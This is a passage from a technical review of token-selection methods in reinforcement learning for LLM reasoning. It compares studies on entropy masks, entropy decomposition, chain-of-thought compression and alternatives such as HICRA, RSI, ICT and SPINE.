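The sparsity figures from all these studies look alike but measure different things.

| Study | Who wrote the text | Score | What the figure counts |
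|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | chat model | rank in the base model | 7.8% of tokens outside the base model's top three |
| Qi and colleagues | another model | Kullback-Leibler divergence | change concentrated in the first few tokens |
| Meng and colleagues | model trained with RLVR | Jensen-Shannon divergence | less than 17% (DAPO) or 2% (SimpleRL) of positions clearly above zero |
| Shen and colleagues | small base model | cross-entropy | about 8% of tokens with marked disagreement |

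The 7.8% and the 17% are based on different measures of change, so they don't show that chat tuning changes less than DAPO. Lin and colleagues don't count a position as shifted if tuning only swaps the order of the base model's two most probable tokens, but such a swap can produce a large Jensen-Shannon divergence. The studies' only shared finding is that each kind of tuning leaves many predictions almost unchanged in the text they examined.

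### Choosing among the base model's candidates

Meng and colleagues found that at about 30% of the divergent positions, those with a Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most probable token was also the base model's most probable token, and only its probability had changed. The trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of divergent positions under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. It had a probability below 0.01 in the base model at about 5% of these positions under DAPO and at almost none under SimpleRL.

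RLVR thus mostly chose among tokens that the base model already considered plausible. Meng and colleagues describe the better solutions as accessible to the base model, but this holds more clearly for single tokens than for whole answers. Suppose a solution needs 38 particular choices and the base model gives each a probability of 0.2. The model would make all 38 only about 3 times in $10^{27}$ attempts. It can still solve some problems in other ways, but a long series of plausible tokens can be too improbable to sample in practice. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may also matter, since they are more common in the stronger DAPO model.

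Meng and colleagues tracked when the changes appear by running intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over answers written by the final model. Divergence from the base model rose throughout training and grew fastest at the positions where it was already large. But the set of divergent positions came to resemble the final set only gradually, with a sharp increase in similarity near the end. The positions that have changed early in training are therefore a poor guide to those that will have changed by the end.

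### Training with divergence as a weight

If a few changed positions produce the gains, giving those positions more weight during training might produce larger gains. Meng and colleagues tried this with DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They multiplied each token's advantage by

$$w_t = 1 + 0.3\left(\sigma(\alpha \cdot \mathrm{KL}_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ estimates how far the model has moved at that token since it sampled the answers. It measures recent change, whereas the comparisons above measure change since the base model. A positive $\alpha$ gives tokens that are moving a weight between 1 and 1.15. A negative $\alpha$ gives them a weight between 0.85 and 1, so tokens that have barely moved count for relatively more. The runs increased $\alpha$ gradually to 50 or lowered it to −50, starting at step 100 or 150. At the upper clipping limit, where a token's probability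 has grown by 28%, the final weights are about 1.10 and 0.90.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DAPO | 33.61 | 18.75 | 75.08 | 42.48 ± 1.35 |
| More weight on tokens that moved | 36.74 | 20.00 | 78.40 | 45.05 ± 0.79 |
| More weight on tokens that had not moved | 35.90 | 19.90 | 78.97 | 44.92 ± 0.05 |

The scores are averages over three training runs, and AMC is another mathematics competition. The two opposite weightings both beat ordinary DAPO by about 2.5 points. Meng and colleagues take this as support for the view that targeted tokens drive the improvement, but if the tokens that changed most were the best ones to train on, reducing their weight should have lowered the scores. The small changes in weight may have helped for reasons that have little to do with which tokens they favoured.

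Results from training on particular tokens are thus still separate from findings of changes at particular tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* partly connects them. In one DAPO step, low-probability tokens accounted for most of the gradient, and the tokens whose probability had grown most by the end of training also tended to have low probabilities. When the team stopped the model from sampling its least likely tokens during training, accuracy dropped substantially, even with a mild limit that kept 95% of the probability. But without those tokens the model also writes different answers and explores fewer solutions, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing updates alone.

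Training length can also distort these comparisons. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base with ordinary DAPO, and its AIME 2024 accuracy stayed between 57% and 60% from about step 80 to step 180, then rose past 70%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the same base model trained on all tokens scored slightly below this plateau. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but stopping an all-token run during such a plateau would make token selection look more useful than it is.

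## What entropy measures in a chain of thought

In the token-swapping experiments, the base model's entropy was the least efficient score for finding positions that matter to accuracy. This may be because entropy adds together several kinds of uncertainty. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates three choices in a sentence like "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12". They are whether to write a connective at all, which connective to write, and which total to give. The next-token distribution at every position mixes these choices, and its entropy is a single number for all of them.

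### Splitting the entropy into three parts

To separate the choices, Papamichalis and Ruane divide the vocabulary into scaffold tokens, which are connectives and formatting tokens, and content tokens, which are all the others. Let $s$ be the total probability of the scaffold tokens at some position. Dividing their probabilities by $s$ gives a distribution $p^S$ over scaffold tokens, with entropy $H^S$. Dividing the other probabilities by $1-s$ gives a distribution $p^C$ over content tokens, with entropy $H^C$.

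A scaffold token $v$ then has probability $p_v = s\,p^S_v$, and its term in the entropy is

$$-p_v \log p_v = -s\,p^S_v \log s \;-\; s\,p^S_v \log p^S_v.$$

Adding this up over all scaffold tokens gives $-s\log s + sH^S$. The same calculation for the content tokens gives $-(1-s)\log(1-s) + (1-s)H^C$. The sum of the two is the entropy at the position:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^S + (1-s)\,H^C,$$

where $H_b(s) = -s\log s - (1-s)\log(1-s)$. The term $H_b(s)$ measures uncertainty about whether a scaffold token comes next. The term $sH^S$ measures uncertainty about which one, weighted by how likely the model is to write one, and $(1-s)H^C$ does the same for content. The formula is exact and holds for any division of the vocabulary.

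Two hypothetical positions show how total entropy can mislead. At position A, the model has just finished a step and is equally likely to write a connective or go straight to the content. If it writes a connective, eight are equally likely. The content itself is almost settled. At position B, the model is in the middle of a calculation and is choosing among about four numbers.

| | Position A | Position B |
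|---|---|---|
| Probability of a scaffold token, $s$ | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Entropy among scaffold tokens, $H^S$ | 2.08 | 0 |
| Entropy among content tokens, $H^C$ | 0.08 | 1.34 |
| Whether to write a scaffold token, $H_b(s)$ | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Which scaffold token, $sH^S$ | 1.04 | 0 |
| Which content token, $(1-s)H^C$ | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| Total entropy, $H$ | 1.77 | 1.47 |

A mask that ranks positions by total entropy would select A before B, although uncertainty about the content is about sixteen times greater at B. The first term alone can be enough for selection. An even choice between writing a connective and not writing one contributes 0.693 nats, just above the 0.672-nat threshold for the top 20% of positions in the measurements by Wang and colleagues. Such a position would be selected even if the model were certain which connective and which content it would write.

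### How much of the entropy comes from connectives

Papamichalis and Ruane's default list contains 71 connectives, such as "wait", "therefore" and "however", together with punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. They left out mathematical operators because these do part of the computation. Function words such as "the" and "of" count as content, so a token labelled "content" may carry little meaning.

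They had several models read the same worked solutions from GSM8K and computed the three terms at each position. They then took the 20% of positions with the highest total entropy and counted those where the two scaffold terms together exceeded the content term. The values in nats in the middle columns are calculated from the shares they report.

| Model | Average entropy | Whether | Which connective | Content | Top-20% positions where the scaffold dominates |
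|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.89 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 2.49 | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.86 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.48 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 27.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 41.4% |

Qwen2.5-Math had further training on mathematical text, and R1-Distill is that model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Across the models trained on mathematics or distilled in this way, scaffold choices dominated at 26% to 41% of high-entropy positions, compared with 0% to 3% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models.

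The contrast with the older models is weak evidence about connectives. GPT-2 was more uncertain about the scaffold than R1-Distill was (0.41 nats against 0.32), but it was so uncertain about the content that the scaffold hardly affected its ranking. Within the Qwen family, scaffold uncertainty rose from 0.13 nats in the general model to 0.23 in the mathematical one and 0.32 in the distilled one. These released models may differ in other ways, so the rise can't be attributed to mathematics or distillation with certainty. The distilled model was also evaluated on solutions in a style unlike its own, and it may have given a high probability to "Wait" at places where a GSM8K author continued.

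The differences within the family largely disappear when the models write their own answers. In their answers to GSM8K questions, scaffold choices dominated at 34.6% of high-entropy positions for the distilled model and 35.3% for the general model. For the kind of text used in reinforcement learning, about a third is therefore a better summary than a range that depends on mathematical training.

Even where scaffold uncertainty dominates, the token at that position may not be a connective. On GSM8K, scaffold tokens filled 31.8% of the distilled model's high-entropy positions, so about two thirds held other tokens. The word lists that gave forking tokens their name rank words by average entropy and don't show how common each word is among the selected positions.

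These figures depend heavily on the choice of list. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 function words to the scaffold, the share of Pythia-410M's high-entropy positions dominated by the scaffold rose from 0.4% to 28.9%. In the distilled model's own answers, the content term fell from 62% to 31% of the entropy. Much of the uncertainty attributed to content under the shorter list must therefore involve function words.

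A mask based on content entropy would select quite different tokens. In the distilled model's own GSM8K answers, the top 20% by total entropy and the top 20% by content entropy shared 57% of their positions, or 34% with the longer list. The better set to train on depends on whether connectives matter for the reasoning.

### Whether connectives steer the reasoning

The main objection to setting connectives aside is that a model may choose its next line of reasoning by choosing a connective. "Wait" might lead it to check the last step, and "So" to accept it. Papamichalis and Ruane agree with this objection in principle and give a small example where it holds completely.

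In the example, a model first writes "Wait" or "So", each with probability 0.5. It then writes its answer, which is always "a" after "Wait" and always "b" after "So". Content entropy is zero at both positions, because the first token is always a connective and that connective determines the second token. The answer still has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the same as a fair coin toss. All of that entropy comes from the choice of connective, so a score based only on content entropy would miss it.

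To test whether real connectives work like this, Papamichalis and Ruane took positions where the distilled model had written a scaffold token, substituted other connectives, and recorded how the distribution of the first content token after them changed. From these distributions they computed the mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about that content token from knowing the connective. It was 0.81 nats, with an interval of 0.76 to 0.85. This is somewhat more than the 0.693 nats that the two words in the example carry about the next token, which is the information in a fair coin toss.

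This rules out the idea that connectives are interchangeable filler. It is much weaker evidence that they determine how the model solves a problem. The list of connectives includes "let" and "note", which are often followed by "me" and "that", both of which count as content. Some of the 0.81 nats may reflect grammar and fixed phrases. Papamichalis and Ruane also warn that the figure can't be converted into a measure of how varied the answers are. Measuring that would require letting the model finish its solution after each substituted connective and comparing the results. Their test would also miss any effect a connective has on the reasoning only several words later.

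Content entropy is a better guide than total entropy to where the model is uncertain about what to write next, but it can miss points where the choice of connective sets the direction of the reasoning.

### Removing parts of a chain of thought

Researchers have also tested what entropy measures by deleting parts of a chain of thought and asking the model to answer from the rest. Earlier work favoured using entropy to choose what to delete, but *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* found no consistent advantage over random pruning. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025), a model's accuracy stayed the same when a skip marker replaced the 80% of reasoning steps with the lowest entropy, whereas random removal began to reduce accuracy at 40% of the steps.

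The low-entropy steps were short, so 80% of them made up only about 40% of the tokens. Removing a random 40% of the steps should also remove about 40% of the tokens. Much of the apparent advantage of removing low-entropy steps could therefore come from counting steps instead of tokens.

Candussio, Scalena and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested six models with up to 120 billion parameters on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. For each question, they selected sentences from the model's reasoning up to a fixed number of tokens, put these in their original order and asked the model to answer immediately.

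With at least half of the text removed, gpt-oss-20b retained 78% to 90% of its full accuracy on AIME 2025 when the kept sentences were chosen at random, 60% to 89% when they were the highest-entropy sentences, and 40% to 79% when they were the lowest-entropy ones. Across models and subjects, neither entropy rule reliably beat random choice, though keeping low-entropy sentences did slightly better in some tests, mostly with the two Qwen3 models.

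The results for single tokens are different, and they varied with the model and the task. On AIME problems, keeping the lowest-entropy tokens was much better than keeping random ones for both Qwen3 models and the smaller Gemma model, but not for the gpt-oss models. Keeping the highest-entropy tokens was usually worse than keeping random ones. On logic puzzles and science questions, the differences were small.

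Candussio and colleagues trace the advantage to numbers. Digits tend to have low entropy in mathematical reasoning and also hold the results of the calculation. When the selection excluded numbers, the remaining low-entropy tokens did far worse than random ones on mathematics. Numbers alone were also nearly useless as text, because a string of digits doesn't show what each one refers to.

They therefore repeated the test with activation patching. The model first reads the complete reasoning, and a program saves its activations at every token. When the model answers from the shortened text, the program replaces the activations at the kept tokens with the saved ones. The table shows how much of the reasoning the six models needed, on average, to reach 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025.

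| Tokens kept | Text only | With saved activations |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | not reached | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | not reached | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

This supports the explanation by numbers, but a saved activation at a digit already includes information from the earlier text. The model had therefore used the deleted words before the program removed them, so the 9% doesn't mean that nine tenths of the reasoning was unnecessary. The table also shows that high-entropy tokens work poorly for reconstructing a solution, even with their original activations.

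### Answers left in the text

Numbers might also help by revealing the answer. A model usually states its answer near the end of its reasoning, often several times, and a number it repeats has low entropy. In an example from Candussio and colleagues, the correct answer is 27, and its digits appear repeatedly in the compressed text. A model given such a text may copy the answer without following any reasoning. Papamichalis and Ruane found that this problem had affected their own compression experiment.

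In that experiment, Papamichalis and Ruane had a model with 1.5 billion parameters solve a problem, then used a program to delete the boxed final answer and a score to choose which of the remaining tokens to keep. The model then had to answer from those tokens. One score was the ordinary token loss. Another, the content loss, excluded all scaffold tokens and gave each content token the loss it would have had if the model could not have written a connective there. For comparison, they also kept random scattered tokens, a random unbroken block, and the beginning or end of the solution.

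Keeping the end of the solution gave such high accuracy that the solutions were checked for answers the model could copy. Among the distilled model's GSM8K solutions, the last quarter still contained the correct answer in 79% of cases, compared with 53% for a random block of the same length and 15% for the first quarter. The experiment was then repeated with the final sentence and every occurrence of the correct answer deleted. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent when half of the tokens remained.

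| Tokens kept | R1-Distill, answers left in | R1-Distill, answers removed | Qwen2.5-Instruct, answers left in | Qwen2.5-Instruct, answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token loss | 20.2 | 8.3 | 25.8 | 6.9 |
| Highest content loss | 52.0 | 12.0 | 39.7 | 14.8 |
| Most attention from later tokens | 25.3 | 16.5 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7 | 12.4 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| Random unbroken block | 61.6 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 24.2 |
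| First half | 40.8 | 34.4 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Last half | 75.1 | 39.1 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Everything | 75.5 | 41.2 | 68.8 | 49.5 |

Content loss at first seemed to beat ordinary token loss by 32 points on the distilled model. When the answers were removed, the lead shrank to about 4 points, except when three quarters of the text was kept, where it was still about 25 points. Selecting by entropy had given nearly the same results as selecting by loss, so the comparison depended on how the method treated connectives, not on which measure it used.

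Without the restated answers, no token score beat a random unbroken block in any of the five combinations of model, test set and budget. With the answers included, content loss had beaten the block in two of the five. The last half also lost its advantage on the distilled model, which suggests that the advantage had come mostly from copying. On the instruction-tuned model, the last half was still far better than a random block, so the end of its solutions must contain more than the answer.

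The correction isn't exact. If the answer is 12 and an earlier step also produces a 12, deleting both damages the reasoning, while an answer restated in other words would remain. The fall from 75.5% to 41.2% with the whole text in place is therefore only a rough estimate of how much accuracy came from copying. Papamichalis and Ruane don't report accuracy without any reasoning text, so a score of 8% or 12% may mean that the selected tokens helped a little, that they didn't help, or that the broken text lowered the model's accuracy.

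They tested only scores that keep tokens with high loss, high entropy or a lot of attention, so their finding doesn't rule out every way of selecting tokens. Candussio and colleagues found that keeping tokens with low entropy worked best as plain text, but neither group compared that rule with an unbroken block after removing the answers.

### Answering from tokens and learning from them

These compression experiments test which tokens a model needs to read, not which predictions a loss mask should select for training. They therefore don't show that high-entropy tokens are the wrong ones to train on.

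If a solution contains "3 × 4 = 12" and later adds 5 to the result, a model that has to continue from a shortened version of the text needs the 12. But in training, a model that already gives "12" a probability of 0.99 has almost nothing to learn at that position. The word "Wait" adds little to a summary of the solution, but raising or lowering its probability in training may change how often the model checks its work.

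Masked training also leaves the text intact, so the large advantage that unbroken blocks had in the compression test has no direct counterpart in masked training. Conversely, the success of training on high-entropy tokens doesn't show that these tokens contain the essential steps.

Papamichalis and Ruane distinguish between tokens to learn from, tokens to answer from and tokens that a model attends to, and they argue that anyone who calls a token important has to say which kind they mean. In an experiment they cite with EPiC, a method for shortening the solutions used as training data, keeping the beginning of a solution worked better than keeping random parts, and keeping the end worked worst. In their own test of answering from shortened solutions, keeping the end worked best when the answers were left in, and on the instruction-tuned model it still worked best when the answers were removed.

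Their decomposition matters more directly for the exploration explanation of entropy masks, which relies on average entropy during training. In one population of positions that they constructed, making the model more certain about connectives lowered total entropy by 46% while the content distributions stayed exactly the same. In another, total entropy rose by 9% although content entropy fell by 79%. If average entropy stays high during a run, the model could therefore be uncertain between different solutions or only between different ways of starting a sentence, and the averages that Wang and colleagues report don't distinguish these cases.

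Papamichalis and Ruane looked for such effects in actual training and found almost none. In six GRPO runs with models of 0.5 billion parameters, average entropy fell by only 0.05 nats. These models solved 3% to 9% of the problems at the first attempt, so in most groups every answer was wrong and every advantage was zero. In a further comparison, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 39.6% without an entropy bonus, 43.2% with a bonus for total entropy and 38.0% with a bonus for content entropy. The standard errors were 4.5 to 8.1 points, so these results don't show that any of the three methods works better than the others.

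In two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a more frequent reward, entropy fell by an average of 0.13 nats, less than the 0.15 set in advance as the threshold for a real decline. About 90% of the fall was in content entropy, so connectives were not the main source of the change in this small case.

None of the reported runs restricted the update to tokens with high content entropy, so it is unknown whether such a mask would beat one based on total entropy. All the measurements of the three parts come from models with at most 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems. Papamichalis and Ruane write that a more informative training test would need a model that solves over 30% of its problems on the first attempt, and five runs for each method.

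## Other ways to choose tokens in reinforcement learning

Total entropy is an imperfect score for choosing tokens because it mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content, as Papamichalis and Ruane showed, and does not depend on which token the model sampled. Several groups agree that some tokens should get more of the update than others, but they replace or correct the entropy score that Wang, Yu and colleagues used in their 20% rule.

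### Planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, choose tokens by their function in a solution. A phrase like "let's try a different approach" counts as planning because it sets the direction of the work. Calculations, substitutions and everything else count as execution. A program finds the planning phrases in three steps:

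1. It extracts every sequence of three to five words from a large collection of correct solutions and turns each into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. It groups similar vectors into clusters, so that different wordings of one idea end up together.
3. It counts how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each cluster and keeps the 20% of clusters with the highest counts.

A token is a planning token if it belongs to one of the remaining phrases. The idea is that planning phrases appear in many solutions but only a few times in each, though the three steps check only that they appear in many solutions. The published list also contains single words such as "but", "so", "now" and "since", which a search for longer phrases could not have produced. When Wang, Xu and colleagues removed a random 30% of the phrases, the curves in their analysis barely changed, but this check did not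 cover the training method they built on the list.

Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that entropy is a poor substitute for function, since many uncertain positions involve only phrasing or calculation. The low share also reflects how rare planning tokens are. The tokens in both groups make up less than 3% of the text and more than half of all planning tokens, so planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text. Even if every planning token had high entropy, they could be at most a fifth of the top 30%. The result also depends on what counts as planning. Choosing one algebraic substitution over another is classed as execution, although it can decide whether a solution succeeds.

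The case for favouring planning tokens is based on training curves from eight models. In several, the model first became much more confident about execution tokens, and then the variety of its planning phrases kept growing, along with accuracy and answer length. Some stronger models did not show the early phase. GPT-4o also classified the errors in wrong answers, and planning errors fell more during training than other errors. These findings are correlations, and longer answers have more room for varied phrases regardless of why they are longer.

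The method, Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA), keeps every token in the update and changes the advantage of the planning tokens:

$$A' = A + \alpha\,|A|, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

The advantage here is the reward minus the group's mean reward, without division by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. For planning tokens, HICRA changes these to 0.90 and −0.20.

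Besides sharpening the credit for good plans, HICRA gives a standing bonus for writing planning phrases. Ordinary advantages add up to zero over the group, so a phrase that occurs once in every answer gets no net push. Under HICRA, the advantages for a planning phrase that occurs once in every answer add up to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20, or 0.60, so the phrase tends to become more likely even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A run that gave the same bonus to other common phrases would show how much of the gain depends on planning.

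HICRA's average score on six mathematics tests was higher than GRPO's by 4.1 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.1 on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On four other tests, HICRA gained 4.4 and 1.0 points over GRPO with two models that also read images. The 3.8-point gain on Qwen2.5-7B is doubtful because HICRA's scores on four of the six mathematics tests are identical to those listed for ORZ, a model that other researchers trained. Some of these scores may be copying errors.

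Wang, Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a bonus for token entropy at every position. The model averaged 34.5, below GRPO's 38.5. This is evidence against encouraging uncertainty everywhere, but it doesn't test the 20% rule, which updates on uncertain positions without rewarding uncertainty, and they did not train a model with that rule.

### Unlikely tokens and large updates

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the large gradients of unlikely tokens can override the updates for likely ones.

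They measured how often a single training step raised the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, as it should. The share of these tokens that became more probable fell as their initial probability rose, and it was slightly below half for tokens that started above 0.75.

Yang and colleagues' simplest remedy multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that rises linearly with the token's probability $p$. If the weight is $0.7 + 0.3p$, a token with probability 0.01 keeps 70% of its advantage, and one with probability 0.99 keeps nearly all of it. The first token's gradient on its own logit is 99 times the second's before weighting and still 70 times afterwards. They nevertheless report that reweighting greatly reduced the number of high-probability tokens whose probabilities moved in the wrong direction. They also propose Lopti, which isolates the low-probability tokens in each mini-batch,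 the portion of the data used for one gradient step.

This advice seems to conflict with the 20% rule. Unlikely tokens occur mostly at uncertain positions, so an entropy mask keeps many of the tokens that reweighting makes less influential.

### The relative surprisal index

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, try to resolve the conflict by comparing the sampled token's loss with the entropy at its position. Their relative surprisal index (RSI) is

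$$\mathrm{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{H_t} = 1 - \frac{\text{token loss}}{\text{token entropy}}.$$

Since entropy is the expected loss of a sampled token, the index averages zero over the tokens the model could have sampled. It is positive for tokens that are less surprising than expected, negative for more surprising ones, and never above 1. The method keeps tokens whose index lies between a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$, and divides the loss of each answer by its number of kept tokens. The table uses the interval from −6 to 0.8, which keeps tokens whose loss is between 0.2 and 7 times the entropy.

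| Probabilities at the position | Sampled token | Loss | Entropy | RSI | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | the likely one | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.82 | no |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | the unlikely one | 4.61 | 0.056 | −81 | no |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | the less likely one | 0.92 | 0.673 | −0.36 | yes |
| twenty equally likely tokens | any | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | yes |

An entropy mask would also leave out the first two rows. Unlike an entropy mask, RSI can discard a very unlikely token at an uncertain position, and it can keep a token at a moderately confident position if that token is neither too expected nor too unlikely. A filter on probability alone would treat every token with probability 0.05 the same way, whereas RSI keeps such a token when there are twenty equally likely options and drops it when the model assigned 0.95 to another token.

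Lv and colleagues tested this difference by training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with fixed probability ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.9. All nine runs scored below ordinary GRPO, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. This supports judging an unlikely token relative to its position, and suggests that excluding all unlikely tokens removes useful ones.

They also give a mathematical argument for the index. If a small change raises the logit of the sampled token, the relative change in the gradient's length divided by the relative change in entropy equals $1/\mathrm{RSI}$. The derivation is correct, but it doesn't show that the model learns more from tokens with an index near zero, because the ratio is large there as a result of the entropy barely changing. A more useful consequence is that raising the sampled token's logit lowers entropy if the index is positive and raises entropy if it is negative.

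The lower bound was −6 for every model, while the upper bound was 0.95 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.9 for the 3-billion and 0.8 for the 7-billion. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because small models still need training on predictable tokens, whereas large ones gain more from exploring. These upper bounds differ more than they appear to. When only two tokens are possible, a bound of 0.8 drops the likelier one if its probability is above about 98.2%. A bound of 0.9 drops it above 99.99%, and a bound of 0.95 drops it only if the other token's probability is below about six in a billion.

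On the smallest model, the upper bound therefore removes mainly tokens that contribute almost no gradient. Yet the average score fell from 14.25 to 12.64 without the bound. Removing these tokens also reduces the divisor of each answer's loss, which gives the remaining tokens more weight, by an amount that varies between answers. This reweighting could explain some of the effect. The effect could also be due to chance, because each result comes from a single random seed.

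The results for different bounds vary irregularly, which also points to chance.

| Model | GRPO | RSI, upper bound 0.8 | RSI, upper bound 0.9 | RSI, upper bound 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 12.55 | 12.69 | 14.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 19.45 | 21.83 | 19.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 31.24 | 29.13 | 30.11 |

The scores are average accuracies on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 and the AMC competitions of 2022 to 2024. All nine RSI runs beat GRPO, which is encouraging. But the headline gains of 2.1, 3.3 and 2.2 points are for the best of the three bounds for each model, and the average gain over all nine runs is 1.3 points. Most of the headline improvement came on AMC, and the gains on the harder AIME problems were between 0.1 and 0.7 points.

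In the same experiments, the 20% rule scored 0.5 points below GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.7 below on the 3-billion and 0.8 above on the 7-billion. This agrees with the suggestion by Wang, Yu and colleagues that small models benefit less from an entropy mask, but the differences are too small for single runs to establish it. The method of Yang and colleagues scored 0.2 to 0.3 points below GRPO at all three sizes.

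Lv and colleagues also report that RSI keeps more of the positions where training changed the model's predictions, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence. They do not give the share of tokens that each interval keeps. A rule that keeps more tokens will keep more of the changed positions even if it is no better at identifying them.

### Distance from the group's average

A different approach compares each answer with the others in its group. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, argue that two next-token distributions can have the same entropy but very different contents, so a single number can't say which way the model might go. Their method, Independent Combinatorial Tokens (ICT), scores a position by how unusual its whole distribution is:

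$$u_{i,t} = \mathrm{JS}\big(p_{i,t},\, \bar{p}_t\big), \qquad \bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j} p_{j,t}.$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the next-token distribution at position $t$ of answer $i$, and $\bar{p}_t$ is the average over the $n_t$ answers that are at least $t$ tokens long. After a warm-up on all tokens, the update uses only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in each answer.

The average combines the same token position across answers, even though the contexts differ. The fiftieth token may be a digit in one answer and a preposition in another. If eight answers have distributions with no tokens in common at some position, each scores 0.497, whether the model was certain or undecided. The score drops when the distributions overlap, as they do for common words. This fits the results of Feng and colleagues, who found that "duck", "seventh" and "remainder" were prominent among the selected tokens,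 while "the", "is" and the marks before the final answer were prominent among the rest.

The formula also favours certain parts of an answer, and this bias is unrelated to reasoning. All scores are zero at the first token, because every answer has the same context there. They are zero again near the end of the longest answer, because no other answers remain to compare it with. When two answers remain, the highest possible score is 0.216.

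Feng and colleagues counted the high-entropy and low-entropy tokens among those selected and found a ratio of 1.03 on GSM8K and 0.99 on MATH. They take this near-equal split as support for their theory. In that theory, raising a token's logit reduces a variant of entropy, $-\log\sum_j p_j^2$, if the token's probability is above $\sum_j p_j^2$, and increases it otherwise. Updating equal numbers of tokens on either side of this threshold should keep the model from becoming too certain or too random.

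The equal split between high- and low-entropy tokens is weak evidence. If "high" and "low" mean above and below the median, a score unrelated to entropy would also produce a ratio of 1. The theory assumes that if a token's probability is near 1 in one answer, its average across the group is too, which holds only while the answers share a context. Feng and colleagues also report an average probability of 0.18 for the selected tokens, with a spread of 0.09. Tokens sampled at low-entropy positions are usually far more probable than that, so this figure is hard to reconcile with an equal split.

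They compared several selection ratios on Qwen2.5-1.5B, testing on GSM8K. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Tokens in the update | Solved at first attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All (GRPO) | 57.45 | 78.45 |
| Most unusual 10% | 66.23 | 85.31 |
| Most unusual 20% | 63.37 | 83.31 |
| Most unusual 30% | 64.45 | 83.76 |
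| Least unusual 90% | 60.62 | 85.08 |
| Random 10% | 63.65 | 84.99 |

The most informative result is a random-selection run that the appendix mentions only briefly. Training on a random 10% of tokens beat GRPO by 6.2 points, compared with 8.8 for ICT, and scored slightly higher than ICT's 20% setting. Training on only the 90% of tokens that ICT would discard also beat training on all of them. Nearly every way of leaving out tokens helped, so the benefit can't come mainly from finding the right ones.

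The GRPO baseline may be too low. The main results list it at 61.51 on the same test, about four points higher, which would cut ICT's lead to 4.7 points and the random run's to 2.1. Changing the distance measure made a larger difference than random selection did. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Kullback-Leibler divergence lowered the score to 58.64, five points below the random run.

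### A separate threshold for each answer

Wu, George and colleagues (2025) keep entropy as the score in *SPINE* but object to selecting a fixed percentage of tokens. Suppose the model is uncertain about ten tokens in a 100-token answer and nearly certain about the rest. Keeping the top 20% would include ten of the nearly certain tokens. In another 100-token answer with 35 uncertain tokens, the same rule would leave out 15 of them.

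SPINE sets the threshold separately for each answer with Otsu's method, a standard way to divide a histogram into two groups. It tries every possible split and keeps the one that maximises

$$\omega_0\,\omega_1\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2,$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of tokens below and above the split and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ their average entropies. In the first answer, this would select the ten uncertain tokens. The objection applies most directly to rules that rank tokens within each answer. It has less force against the rule of Wang, Yu and colleagues, which sets one threshold for the whole batch.

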